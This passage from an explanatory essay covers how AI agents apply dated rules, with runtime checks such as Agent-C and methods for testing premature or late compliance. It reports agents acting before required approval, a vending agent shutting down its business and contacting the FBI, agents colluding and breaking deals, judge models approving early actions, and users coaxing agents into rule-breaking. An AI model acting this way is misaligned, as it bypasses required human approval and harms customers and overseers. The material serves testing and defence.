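| Qwen3-8B, yes or no | 0.644 | 0.597 | 79 ms |
| Qwen3-0.6B, writes a suggestion first | 0.505 | 0.485 | 3,927 ms |
| Fixed rule | 0.585 | 0.496 | 0.0003 ms |

One desktop assistant checks every 15 seconds by default, or 240 times an hour. At that rate, the model that writes a suggestion first would run for almost 16 minutes of every hour, while the linked-events program would run for under 3 seconds. The linked-events program also needs less memory, about 220 MiB compared with roughly 16 GB for Qwen3-8B.

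The complete system, which also identifies the relevant files and pages for the language model, improved the quality of suggestions for all 14 models tested, by an average of 16.7 points. The trigger contributed only a small part of this gain. When Liu and colleagues removed it and called the language model at every event, the score fell by 3.2 points.

The results show that a company needn't run a large model continuously just to decide whether to activate it. They don't show that language models in general are poor triggers, because the ones in the comparison were small. An AUC of 0.738 means that, given one case that calls for action and one that doesn't, even the best trigger ranks them the wrong way round about a quarter of the time. That may be acceptable for offers of help, which a user can ignore, but not for starting a new refund rule. When a rule has a fixed start date, the software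 can compare that date with the clock instead of estimating when to act. A learned trigger is more useful for conditions that are hard to state exactly, such as a customer becoming unhappy.

### Acting on an event that hasn't happened

A well-timed check still fails if the agent assumes an event has happened because its expected date has arrived. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench test, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business, ordering stock, waiting for deliveries and refilling the machine. According to the researchers, quoted in The Decoder, all models had runs that went wrong, for reasons that included "misinterpreting delivery schedules" and "forgetting orders". One Claude agent wrongly concluded that it had to shut the business down and tried to contact the FBI.

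If a supplier promises delivery on 5 March, an agent may count the goods as stock that morning and try to refill the machine before they arrive. It should wait for the delivery notice or check the storeroom. Conditional rules need the same kind of check. If a company announces that a refund policy will start when a merger closes, "expected on 1 March", an agent that switches to the policy on 1 March without checking will comply prematurely if the merger is late.

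Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a later version that covers a simulated year and adds delayed and failed deliveries, so an agent can't rely on the promised date. Newer models can complete such a year with money left. In a competition between three agents, Claude Opus 5 finished first with an average balance of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). But good prices can make up for bad timing, so the balance doesn't measure how often an agent misjudged a delivery.

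Late-2026 models still act before a condition is met, even when slowness can't be the cause. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) places an agent in a simulated office for a working day and counts each turn as 30 simulated seconds, however long the model really takes, so a missed deadline is a mistake in judgement or in ordering the work. The best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest reasoning effort, passed 68.2% of tasks on a single run but only 50.0% on all three attempts.

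In one task, the agent manages a television schedule and has to move an advertiser's programme. It may offer the advertiser a new slot only after the sales manager agrees in writing. GPT-6.2 Astra waited for this approval in one of three runs. In the other two it offered a slot before it had approval, and in one of those it later tried to withdraw the offer.

Across nine models, higher reasoning effort cut failures to do something required by 30%, but it cut failures to hold back, which include early actions as well as leaked secrets and other lapses, by only 10%. Other models may also fail to catch early actions. Barres and colleagues had five models read the two failed television runs three times each and judge whether the agent had handled the day well. The models said yes all 30 times, and in 19 of those answers they described the early offer and approved of it.

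## Checking effective dates in software outside the model

A short program could have stopped GPT-6.2 Astra's early offer in the television task by checking for the sales manager's recorded approval before any message went to the advertiser. Deciding whether the manager's email amounts to approval still takes a language model.

The work of applying dated rules can be split the same way. The model reads an announcement, extracts the start date, the reference event and any condition, and identifies which booking a customer means. Ordinary code stores the dates, compares them, and refuses any action that the governing rule forbids.

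*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) explains why the refusal should come from outside the model. A system prompt makes forbidden actions less likely but doesn't rule them out. A voluntary check doesn't either, because the agent can skip it. Only a check that every action must pass through can guarantee that forbidden actions are blocked.

### What the system knew, and when

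Suppose on 20 December the invented airline postpones its $150 compensation from 1 January to 1 February. A database with one start date per rule would overwrite 1 January with 1 February. It would give the right amount from then on, but nobody could tell from it whether an agent that quoted $150 on 15 December for a 5 January flight had made a mistake.

A bitemporal database avoids this by storing, for each entry, the period when the rule applies and the period when the system held that information. The software never overwrites an entry. When the airline postpones the change, the software closes the old entries and adds new ones.

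| Entry | Amount | Applies to departures | Held in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | Before 1 January | 10 November to 20 December |
| 2 | $150 | From 1 January | 10 November to 20 December |
| 3 | $100 | Before 1 February | Since 20 December |
| 4 | $150 | From 1 February | Since 20 December |

A query needs two dates, the date $t$ of the reference event and the date $k$ of the knowledge to use. It returns the entry whose rule runs from $s$ to $e$ and which the system held from $r$ to $c$, where

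$$s \le t < e \quad\text{and}\quad r \le k < c.$$

For the flight on 5 January, a query based on what was known on 15 December returns entry 2, so the agent's quote of $150 was correct at the time. The same query based on what was known on 22 December returns entry 3, so the airline will owe $100. The agent should use the latest information when paying a claim, while a reviewer judging a past action should use what was known on the day of that action.

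A clerk may enter a change in the database after it is announced. If the postponement was entered only on 23 December, an agent that quoted $150 on the 22nd was wrong because of the late entry, not because it misread anything. The database should therefore store the announcement date in a separate column.

The AI Act is a real example. In March 2026, Kaptein and colleagues wrote that its high-risk duties would take effect that August. A query about whether the Annex III duties apply on 1 September 2026 returns yes if it uses what was known that March, but no if it uses what was known on 1 August, after the postponement.

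### A check before each tool call

The software can run a check like this one whenever the agent proposes an action.

```
check(call, now):
    rules = entries on the topic of this call, as known now
    governing = empty list
    for each rule in rules:
        as_of = date of the rule's reference event, from company records
                (or now, if the reference event is this call)
        if as_of is missing: return ASK
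        if as_of < rule.start or as_of >= rule.end: skip this rule
        if rule.condition is unknown: return ASK
        if rule.condition is false: skip this rule
        add rule to governing
    if governing does not contain exactly one rule: return ASK
    if the call breaks that rule: return BLOCK and the reason
    return ALLOW
```

On 3 January, an agent proposes to pay $150 for a flight that left on 28 December. The code reads the departure date from the booking record, finds that the $100 rule applies, and blocks the payment. It gives the agent the reason, so the agent can pay $100 instead. The code would also block a payment of $100 for a February flight, so it catches agents applying the old rule too late as well as applying the new rule too early.

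A conditional rule may have no start date at first. Suppose a new refund policy takes effect when a merger closes. Until then, its condition is false and the old policy applies. Once the merger closes, both policies match, so the check returns ASK instead of choosing one. This continues until someone enters the closing date as the old policy's end date and the new policy's start date.

This check runs only on tool calls, so it can't catch a wrong amount in a reply the agent writes without calling a tool. This could happen if a customer asks on 20 December what they would get for a January delay. The company can provide a tool that looks up the amount and tell the agent to quote only from it, but the agent may not follow that instruction. Payments are easier to protect because the payment tool can take a booking number instead of an amount and use code to calculate what the airline owes.

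### Enforcing the order of actions

The best-developed checks of this kind enforce the order in which an agent acts. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which tests each proposed tool call against rules written in a small formal language. A rule can require one call to come before or after another, require a sequence of calls, or set a condition on every call to a particular tool. For example, a rule can require an agent to identify a customer before it opens an order. A function called `state` reads the company's database, so the rule can also require that the order belongs to that customer.

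Agent-C records every call with its inputs and outputs. When the model proposes a new call, Agent-C adds it to this record and translates the record and the rules into logic. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, then checks whether the agent could still satisfy every rule. If not, Agent-C rejects the call and the model has to produce another.

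Kamath and colleagues prove that if the record satisfies the rules, it will still satisfy them after any tool call that Agent-C returns is added. This guarantee is stronger for forbidden actions than for required ones. If a rule requires an agent to close every file it opens, Agent-C lets the agent continue as long as it could still close the file. If the model tries to finish without closing it, Agent-C ends the session with an error, but it can't make the model close the file.

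The researchers tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline customer-service tasks. A task counted as completed if the agent did what the customer needed and broke no rule.

| Model and setting | Followed rules, alone | Followed rules, Agent-C | Completed task, alone | Completed task, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
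| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

The 100% scores follow from the proof if the rules are written correctly, and an agent that did nothing would also break few rules. The completion rates are more informative. They rose for every model, so the checks didn't simply stop agents from working, but even with Agent-C the agents failed more than half of the airline tasks. With Qwen3-32B, the checks also made tasks take 44% longer on average.

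Users tried to get agents to break the rules in 34 further tasks. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of the retail cases and 12% of the airline cases, compared with none when it used Agent-C.

### From order to calendar dates

Kamath and colleagues call their rules temporal, but time in Agent-C is a position in the list of calls. If $P$ must come after $Q$, the rule requires

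$$\text{call}_i = P \;\Rightarrow\; \text{call}_j = Q \text{ for some } j < i.$$

The numbers $i$ and $j$ count calls, so an approval from five months ago is as valid as one from five minutes ago. The language has no clock and no date type. A developer can still supply a date through `state`, as in this invented rule for the airline.

```
before(
  pay(booking = b, amount = a), True,
  get_booking(booking = c),
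  b == c && state(amount_due(b)) == a
)
```

The agent must look up the booking before it pays, and the payment must equal the amount `amount_due` finds in the bitemporal database. If the airline postpones the change, the developer doesn't have to edit the rule. But the proof guarantees only that the payment matches the database, so if the database has the wrong start date, Agent-C will enforce the wrong amount.

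The software can usually check a rule about the order of actions against its own record of what the agent did, but it needs information from elsewhere to check a rule about dates.

| Rule | What the software needs |
|---|---|
| Identify the customer before opening an order | The record of the agent's calls |
| Send no customer files to a partner firm from 1 March | A clock |
| Pay $150 for departures from 1 February | The departure date in the booking |
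| Answer each complaint within 14 days | The date of the complaint, and something to start the agent in time |

AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses a simpler language. Each rule names an event that triggers it, conditions to check, and a response. The response can stop the agent, ask the user, have the model reconsider, or run a predefined action. A developer writes each condition as a function that returns true or false, so it can easily compare dates. For instance, a rule triggered by a payment could stop the agent if the flight departs before 1 February and the amount is over $100.

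Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on physical and technical risks, not on dates. With hand-written rules, it stopped over 90% of unsafe runs by a coding agent and all the hazardous actions of a simulated household robot. The robot's success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. AgentSpec also kept a self-driving system within the law in all eight test scenarios. Checking the conditions took under 3 milliseconds on average, so there is no need to leave a date comparison to the model for the sake of speed.

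AgentSpec did less well on Kamath and colleagues' customer-service tasks. Agents based on three Qwen3 models followed the rules in 84% to 86% of retail tasks and 65% to 79% of airline tasks. The team wrote the AgentSpec rules for this comparison themselves, and AgentSpec's developers might have gotten better results. Neither team reports separate results for rules with calendar dates.

### A policy function without a clock

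Kaptein and colleagues propose a more general design but report no experiments. They describe each policy $j$ as a function

$$\pi_j(A, P, s^*, \Sigma) \to [0,1],$$

where $A$ is the agent's identity and registered details, $P$ is the list of steps it has taken, $s^*$ is the action it proposes, and $\Sigma$ is a record shared by all the company's agents. The result is the probability that the action would violate the policy. The same inputs must always give the same result, so that an auditor can reproduce each decision.

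One of their example policies restricts an agent to certain hours of the day. They list it as depending only on $A$, and conclude that the software can check it once, before the task starts. But the policy also depends on the current time, which isn't one of the four inputs. An auditor who ran the function again the next morning could get a different answer. A single check would also miss a ban that starts while the agent is working. The software should record the time as an input and check the policy at every step.

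The software combines the policies into one score, the probability that the action violates at least one of them:

$$v = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j).$$

The formula for combining policy scores assumes that the violations are independent. Ten policies that each score an action at 0.07 produce a combined score of 0.52, which might be enough to block the action even though no single policy would. A policy about dates should return 0 or 1 when the dates are known, and request the missing date when they aren't.

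They recommend running a new policy first in a mode that records violations without blocking anything. A company can do this in the weeks between the announcement and the start date by running the new rule on copies of real cases with their dates moved forward. They also recommend blocking all actions if the checking software fails. That is sensible for payments, but if the agent has to send a legal notice by midnight, blocking it makes the notice late, so the software should also alert a person.

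### Date calculations in code

Some AI-built agents already leave date calculations to code. Devanathan and colleagues describe a Python function that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote for its agent at Redwood Inference. It calculates for how many hours an incident affected a customer, and can count only the hours within 30 days of the start of the customer's contract. It takes the latest of the start times and the earliest of the end times:

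$$\text{hours} = \max\big(0,\; \min(\text{ends}) - \max(\text{starts})\big).$$

Suppose a contract began at 00:00 on 1 March, so the 30 days end at 00:00 on 31 March. An incident lasts from 20:00 on 30 March to 04:00 the next day, and affects the customer from 22:00 to 02:00. The function returns two hours, because the two hours after midnight fall outside the 30 days.

The model still had to choose to call this function and supply the right times. The benchmark's instructions allowed code only inside tools that the model could call, and barred that code from making decisions on its own. Devanathan and colleagues don't compare builds with and without the function, so the example shows that a strong model chose this design but not how much the design helped.

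Code inside a tool can also block an action. GPT-6.1 Sol built a tool that disables a customer's access key only if the person asking is listed as an administrator or security contact. At Skyway, most builders left the refund and credit tools without checks. A check that compared the notice given with the 72-hour limit could have blocked the cancellation payments that many agents wrongly made.

### When the check gets it wrong

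Code applies an effective date strictly even when the date is wrong. If the database still has 1 January as the start of the $150 rule, the check will block the correct $100 for every January flight, which would do more damage than a model that occasionally misreads the announcement.

Models make mistakes when they turn written rules into code. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules. The rules caught 87% of risky code in new cases and prevented five of the eight traffic violations. One rule applied a speed limit for fog and rain only in the fast lane. Another, meant to prevent dangerous pouring, banned all pouring, even to water a plant. A model could similarly drop the words "for departures" from the airline's rule and apply the rule to every claim.

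Kamath and colleagues got better results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote Agent-C rules for the retail tasks, and agents scored the same with these rules as with the hand-written ones. The model had a precise policy document and a detailed example to follow, which company announcements often don't provide.

The software can catch invented dates by requiring the model to quote the sentence that contains the date and rejecting the entry if the quotation isn't in the document. Devanathan and colleagues used this method to check another model's statements about which rules an agent held. The check wouldn't catch a date quoted accurately from a draft, or a model that reads 1/2/2027 as 2 January when the writer meant 1 February. A person should therefore approve each entry, since approval takes little time and one entry may decide thousands of cases.

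A wrong reference event is harder to notice because all the dates may be correct. If the database ties the $150 to the claim date instead of the departure date, the code will overpay for a January flight claimed in February. Before the rule starts, the company can run both readings on past cases with their dates moved forward. Where the results differ, the people who wrote the rule can say which one they intended.

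Some conditions are hard for any program to observe. Suppose a stricter refund rule starts for each customer "once we have explained it to them". The email system records that the company sent a message, but not whether the message explained the rule. The database should list the condition as unknown until a named person confirms that it has been met.

Kamath and colleagues added a tool to their tests that records a customer's approval of an action, and Agent-C requires a call to this tool before certain changes. Because the model makes that call, Agent-C can verify only that the model reported an approval. An agent that misunderstood the customer could record an approval the customer didn't give and still score 100% for following the rules. Having the customer press a button to approve the action would provide better evidence.

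Replacing an old policy with a new one for every case at once causes problems for work already in progress. Kaptein and colleagues expect policy changes to take effect immediately across all agents. Suppose a shop approves a return on 30 December under its 30-day limit and has to send the refund on 3 January. A 14-day limit applies to returns requested from 1 January. If the software switches policies at midnight on 1 January, it will block a refund that the shop owes. If the check uses the request date as the reference event, it applies the 30-day rule and allows the refund.

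The opposite error can happen when the new rule governs the agent's own action. If every refund sent from 1 January needs a second manager's approval, one approval from December isn't enough for a refund sent in January. An Agent-C rule that required only "an approval before a refund" would still allow that refund, so the company would have to change the rule to require two approvals.

Companies often cache policies, which means keeping a temporary copy so that the software doesn't have to query the database every time. A copy made shortly before a rule changes can outlast the change, so it should expire at

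$$\min(\text{time of lookup} + \text{maximum age},\; \text{next scheduled change}).$$

This handles a change that the database already lists, but not a postponement that someone enters after the lookup. Before an action that the company can't reverse, the software should query the database again instead of using the copy.

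## Testing for premature and late compliance

A company can test its agent by giving it the same request at several times around the start of a rule. For example, the New York subscription company's cancellation fee rises from $20 to $30 at the start of 2027. The tester starts a new conversation at five different times around that change. In each conversation, a simulated customer asks to cancel, and the agent can look up the account, charge a fee and close the subscription.

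| Clock in New York | Correct fee |
|---|---|
| 1 December, 12:00 | $20 |
| 31 December, 23:59 | $20 |
| 1 January, 00:00 | $30 |
| 1 January, 00:01 | $30 |
| 1 February, 12:00 | $30 |

An agent that charges $30 on 1 December has ignored or misread the start date. One that is right on 1 December but wrong at 23:59 on 31 December may be using UTC, where it is already 1 January. The run at exactly midnight detects software that applies the new rule only after the start time, instead of from the start time onward.

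Only the simulated time should differ between runs. Within each run, the system prompt, message timestamps and clock tool have to show the same time. The company's notices should all date from before 1 December, or the agent in January will have more documents than the agent in December. If the agent takes two minutes over a request that arrived at 23:59, the correct fee is still $20, because the fee depends on when the request arrived. When a rule governs the agent's own action, the tester has to stop the clock while the agent works or grade each action by when it happened.

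### Versions of the rule

The same five runs can then test other announcements. In this table, every version except the first replaces or adds to the original notice.

| Version | What the agent can find | 31 Dec, 23:59 | 1 Jan, 00:01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | A notice setting the fee at $30 from 1 January | $20 | $30 |
| Postponed | A later notice moving the start to 1 March | $20 | $20 |
| Withdrawn | A later notice cancelling the increase | $20 | $20 |
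| Condition not met | $30 once a new billing system opens, "expected 1 January"; it is still closed | $20 | $20 |
| Condition met | The same notice; the system opens at midnight | $20 | $30 |
| Draft | A proposal that nobody has approved | $20 | $20 |
| Other reference event | $30 for subscriptions bought from 1 January; this customer bought in March | $20 | $20 |

The tester shouldn't combine all these runs into one score. Across seven versions and five clock times, $20 is correct in 29 of the 35 combinations, so an agent that never raises the fee would score 83%.

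The test also needs rules that differ in whom they help and in whether they allow the agent more or less. These four would do:

| | Favours the user | Burdens the user |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter | The agent must ask before sharing an address | The agent may refund purchases for 14 days, not 30 |
| Looser | The agent may refund $100 without approval, not $50 | The agent may suspend an account after one missed payment, not two |

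An agent that applies both user-friendly rules early and both burdensome rules late is probably being generous to customers, and a more accurate clock won't change that. An agent that applies both stricter rules early is probably being cautious. A tester who used only fee increases couldn't distinguish generosity or caution from confusion about dates.

Five clock times, seven versions and four rules make 140 combinations. With ten different customers in each, the full test takes 1,400 conversations.

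### Four measures

The main comparison uses the adopted version just before and just after the start. The two error rates are

$$\text{premature rate} = \frac{\text{runs that apply the new rule while the old one governs}}{\text{all runs that the old rule governs}},$$

$$\text{late rate} = \frac{\text{runs that keep to the old rule after the new one governs}}{\text{all runs that the new rule governs}}.$$

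The third measure is pair accuracy. Each pair consists of the same customer's request at 23:59 and 00:01, and the agent passes only if it charges the right fee both times. An agent that picks a fee at random passes a quarter of pairs. The twin and boundary tickets in the customer-support benchmark used the same principle.

The fourth comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people distinguish two situations from how ready they are to respond. Here, a hit is applying the new rule when it governs, and a false alarm is applying it when it doesn't. If $H$ is the hit rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate, then

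$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)],$$

where $z$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.975)\approx 1.96$. Sensitivity, $d'$, is zero when the agent can't tell the two situations apart. The criterion, $c$, is negative when the agent leans towards the new rule and positive when it leans towards the old one.

A rate of 0% or 100% would make $z$ infinite. The usual remedy, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to each count of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of runs used to calculate each rate.

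The next table shows these measures for four invented agents, each with 100 pairs. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals calculated with Wilson's method, which works well for small counts and for rates near 0% or 100%.

| Agent | Premature | Late | Accuracy | Pairs right | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always newest | 100% (96–100) | 0% (0–4) | 50% | 0% (0–4) | 0.00 | −2.58 |
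| Hasty | 36% (27–46) | 4% (2–10) | 80% | 60% (50–69) | 2.05 | −0.67 |
| Slow | 4% (2–10) | 36% (27–46) | 80% | 60% (50–69) | 2.05 | +0.67 |
| Careful | 5% (2–11) | 5% (2–11) | 95% | 90% (83–94) | 3.21 | 0.00 |

For the hasty agent, $H$ is 96.5/101, or 0.955, and $F$ is 36.5/101, or 0.361. The $z$ values are 1.70 and −0.35, so $d'$ is 2.05 and $c$ is −0.67. The approximate 95% intervals are 1.56 to 2.55 for $d'$ and −0.92 to −0.42 for $c$, so the lean towards the new rule is unlikely to be chance. These intervals treat the December and January runs as independent. Since the two runs in each pair share a customer, it is safer to resample whole pairs many times and measure how much the results vary.

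The hasty and slow agents have the same accuracy, pair accuracy and sensitivity, but the hasty agent overcharges 36 in 100 customers before the new rule starts, and the slow agent undercharges 36 in 100 after it starts. The two errors are not equally harmful, so which agent is worse depends on which error does more harm.

In these counts, every run ends in a charge of $20 or $30. Real agents may also charge a different amount, ask a manager or give up, and the tester should report those outcomes separately.

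### How a single accuracy figure hides the newest-rule habit

Suppose the company skips the paired test and instead grades 200 logged cancellations, 20 from late December and 180 from January. The agent that always charges the newest fee gets all 180 January cases right and scores 90%, with an interval of 85% to 93%. Another agent that gets one in ten cases wrong in each month also scores 90%.

The first agent overcharged all 20 December customers, and the second overcharged two. Grading 2,000 cancellations in the same proportions would narrow the interval around 90% but would not show the difference between the agents. Separate premature rates do show it. The rate is 100% for the first agent (interval 84% to 100%) and 10% for the second (3% to 30%).

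Real models show the same pattern when they decide whether to act. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two small models on a benchmark about when to call a tool. Both had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on cases that needed the tool and cases that didn't) of about 65%. One seldom called the tool even when it should have, while the other called it on most examples, including many that didn't need it.

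Dong and colleagues also wrote questions in which the required knowledge stays the same and only the situation changes. A humidifier, for instance, is a good choice for a very dry room but a bad one for a dangerously wet room. Among 21 open models with a well-measured criterion, 18 were too reluctant to act. But a model's criterion on these questions didn't consistently predict its criterion on other benchmarks, so a company can't assume from these results that its agent will be slow to apply new rules.

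The right fix depends on the values of $d'$ and $c$. When Dong and colleagues trained four models to act more readily, sensitivity didn't change significantly. On other benchmarks, accuracy rose where a model had been too reluctant to act, and mostly fell or stayed about level where it had been too ready. Similar training would help the slow agent but make the hasty one worse.

A new instruction in the system prompt can have the same limited effect. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies $d'$ and $c$ to refusals, counting the refusal of an unsafe request as a hit. It reports that prompts changed how readily models refused more than how well they told safe requests from unsafe ones. If a company warns the hasty agent not to apply rules early, the premature rate may fall only because the agent now applies every rule later. The tester should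 therefore measure both rates again after any change to the prompt.

The criterion also depends on both the model and the prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026) asked models whether texts came from an AI, and raised the share of AI texts stated in the prompt from 20% to 80%. The criterion shifted reliably in all 14 comparisons where models weren't already giving nearly the same answer to everything, and $d'$ shifted reliably in three. A test with a simplified prompt may therefore give the wrong $c$ for the agent that customers use.

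### Moving every date, or only the clock

All these measures require the tester to know the correct fee. That may be hard for a complicated refund, but the tester may still know how two answers should be related. Software engineers call checking this relation metamorphic testing.

Let $f(t,s)$ be the fee the agent charges when the clock reads $t$ and the rule starts at $s$. If the tester moves the clock, the start and every other date in the documents by the same amount $\Delta$, the fee should stay the same:

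$$f(t+\Delta,\; s+\Delta) = f(t,s).$$

If only the clock moves, and it crosses the start, the fee should change:

$$f(s-1\text{ minute},\; s) \ne f(s,s).$$

If the applicable rule depends on another event, such as the date of purchase, changing only the current date should not change the agent's behavior. Some faulty agents pass some of these tests.

| Agent | Equal shift | Crossing the start | Purchase date decides |
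|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Always charges the newest fee | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Always goes by today's date | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Believes it is always 2024 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Swaps the old and new fees | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The agent that believes it is 2024 never charges $30 for a rule that starts in 2027. If the tester moves every date back four years, the agent charges $30 even before the rule starts. The agent that swaps the fees passes all three tests but always charges the wrong fee, so the tester should also specify the direction of the change and include some cases with known answers.

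A tester who shifts every date by the same amount has to check for calendar effects. A shift of 364 days keeps the days of the week but moves a start date of 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2027. A shift of 26 weeks moves New York into summer time, so the tester has to shift local times and then convert them to UTC. Rules that count business days can give a different answer after a shift because the new period may contain different holidays.

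*A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) measures how well models cope with mistaken dates by making the years in questions wrong by one, five or ten. Accuracy fell, but less when the year was off by five than by one or ten. This test differs from an equal shift, in which every date moves by the same amount. No date is then mistaken, so any change in the answer is an error.

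### Metamorphic tests for statutes

*Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (2022) applies the method to tax software. It starts from the legal principle that similar cases should have similar outcomes, and checks a program by comparing its results for similar taxpayers. According to *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models* (2025), researchers using this approach found that the code of an open-source tax program hadn't been correctly updated for new tax legislation. This error is close to late compliance by an AI agent.

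Padhye (2024), in *AI-Driven Statutory Reasoning via Software Engineering Methods*, proposed using such tests when a language model interprets a statute. One of his examples concerns the US standard deduction, which taxpayers subtract from their income. He asked Claude 3 Opus whether the basic deduction for a single person could fall from one year to the next between 2018 and 2025. The model replied that it couldn't, because inflation adjustments only increase the amount.

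Padhye then turned the question into a test. If $D(X, I_X)$ is the deduction for year $X$ when the price index for the previous year is $I_X$, the deduction never falls if

$$D(X, I_X) \le D(Y, I_Y) \quad\text{whenever } X < Y.$$

A program chose random years and index values, and the model calculated each deduction step by step. The test soon found a counterexample. With an index of 168.1 for 2024 and 167.0 for 2025, the deduction fell from $14,600 to $14,500. The statute requires rounding the increase down to a multiple of $50, which would make the first figure $14,550. The deduction falls either way, so the comparison was right even though the first amount was wrong.

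Padhye also suggests altering a rule slightly and looking for a case where the two versions give different answers, which is a good way to check a set of clock times. If the new cancellation fee started at midnight UTC instead of midnight in New York, the correct answer would change at only one of the five times, 23:59 on 31 December. Without a run at that time, the test couldn't detect the time zone error.

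*An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues, 2025) extended these tests to three or more related cases, because comparing only two can miss a systematic error. For instance, a program that wrongly taxes all income at 12% charges $2,400 on $20,000 instead of $2,168, but it still passes a test that tax never falls as income rises.

Their "threshold jump" test compares the tax on three incomes, such as $35,000, $40,525 and $48,000, where the rate rises from 12% to 22% at the middle one. Tax should rise by 12% of the added income between the first and second, and by about 17.8% between the first and third. The flat-rate program gives 12% both times and fails. A "saturation" test checks that the result stays the same where a credit has reached its limit. Comparing runs from before and after a rule's start date is like the threshold test, while comparing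 runs on the same side of that date is like the saturation test.

Bae points out that Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues used only the tax year 2021, so their tests don't cover any change in the law. Bae also objects that they don't check whether a relation reflects just one reading of the statute.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tests agents on equivalent versions of the same request, a method called metamorphic testing. Two versions count as equivalent if they should leave the company's records in the same final state, whatever the agent writes. Some versions change the date format or replace a calendar date with "tomorrow". When Gupta combined these changes with synonyms, irrelevant details and corrections during the task, the pass rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1%. The result doesn't show how much of the drop came from the date changes, and the test used only 20 tasks and two older models.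 Still, a tester can easily write three copies of the same notice, dated "1 January 2027", "2027-01-01" and "the first day of next year", and check that the agent charges the same fee for each.

### Finding the cause of an error

When the agent charges the wrong fee, the tester can ask it three questions: what the date and time are in New York, when the new fee starts and for which requests, and which fee governs this request. The tester should put each question to a separate copy of the conversation, saved just before the agent acted, because a question may remind the agent and change its action.

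The next table gives an invented breakdown of the hasty agent's 36 premature charges.

| Date and time | Rule's start | Governing fee | Runs | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 4 | The clock |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Finding or reading the notice |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 7 | The comparison or the reference event |
| Right | Right | Right | 20 | Using the answer when acting |

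Fixing the clock would prevent at most four of these errors. In the 20 runs in the last row, the agent could state the right fee when asked but didn't charge it. Similarly, the models in the Chinese court cases could answer direct questions about old and new law but failed to apply the answers. A check in the payment tool would help most with these 20 runs. The tester should also question the agent after some correct charges, because an agent that gets the start date wrong can still charge the right fee by luck.

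Asking the agent which fee governs may lead it to compare dates that it never compared before acting. A firmer test changes the information the agent is given. In one set of runs, the tester adds the sentence "The time in New York is 23:59 on 31 December", and in a second set, an equally long sentence about the customer's account number. If premature charges become less frequent only in the first set, the agent was missing the time or not using it.

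Zhang and colleagues checked their memory tasks in two ways that would also suit a test of dates. A strong model had to solve each task from the essential messages, without the conversation in between. It also had to fail when it saw only the final message, which showed that it couldn't guess the answer. Likewise, in the cancellation test, an agent with no notice of the increase should never charge $30. If it does, it has found the figure somewhere else, perhaps in a file left over from another run.

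### Scoring the record as well as the reply

The agent's reply and the charge it enters need separate scores, because either can be wrong when the other is right. An agent may write "The fee is $20, because the increase starts tomorrow" and then enter 30 in the payment tool. A tester who reads only the reply would pass this run. The agent may also charge $20 correctly but tell the customer that it charged $30, an error that doesn't appear in the billing record.

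The tester should check the log of actions for premature charges, duplicates and reversals, as well as checking the final balance. If the agent charges $30 and then refunds $10, the balance is right, but the agent applied the new rule early and then corrected the charge. If a customer only asks in December what a January cancellation will cost, the billing record should stay unchanged, so the tester needs to check the reply for errors.

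The grading program can also be wrong. Devanathan and colleagues tested theirs by altering each expected field, label and action in turn and confirming that the program rejected every altered result. For the fee test, the program should at least reject a correct fee charged to the wrong account, an incorrect amount charged to the right account, and a second charge.

### Dates that contradict each other

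A simulated date can clash with cues the tester doesn't control. Some companies add the real date to the model's instructions on their own servers. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, found that GPT-5.1 had access to the current date even with an empty system prompt. If the test sets the clock to 1 January while a hidden line gives a date in October, an agent that charges $20 may be following the hidden date. File dates, web searches and tool logs can cause the same problem. Devanathan and colleagues set all file modification times to a common value during updates and supplied simulated time to every agent. A tester should also ask the agent for the date in a few extra runs before starting.

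Even an irrelevant date can change a model's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave nine open models questions that didn't depend on time and changed only the date in the system prompt. Between the best and worst dates of 2024, accuracy differed by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 14 points on maths. No date was consistently better than the others. Two dates chosen in advance will usually differ by less than the year's best and worst, but the effect is large enough that a test comparing two dates needs a control.

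As a control, the tester uses a fee that doesn't change, moves the clock across the same midnight, and counts how often the agent's charge changes anyway. If it changes in 4 pairs out of 100, a few of the changes in the main test are probably noise too. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing the date from the prompt where possible, but a test of timing can't do that. Their other advice, to fix the date and report it with the results, still applies.

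### Agents that recognise a test

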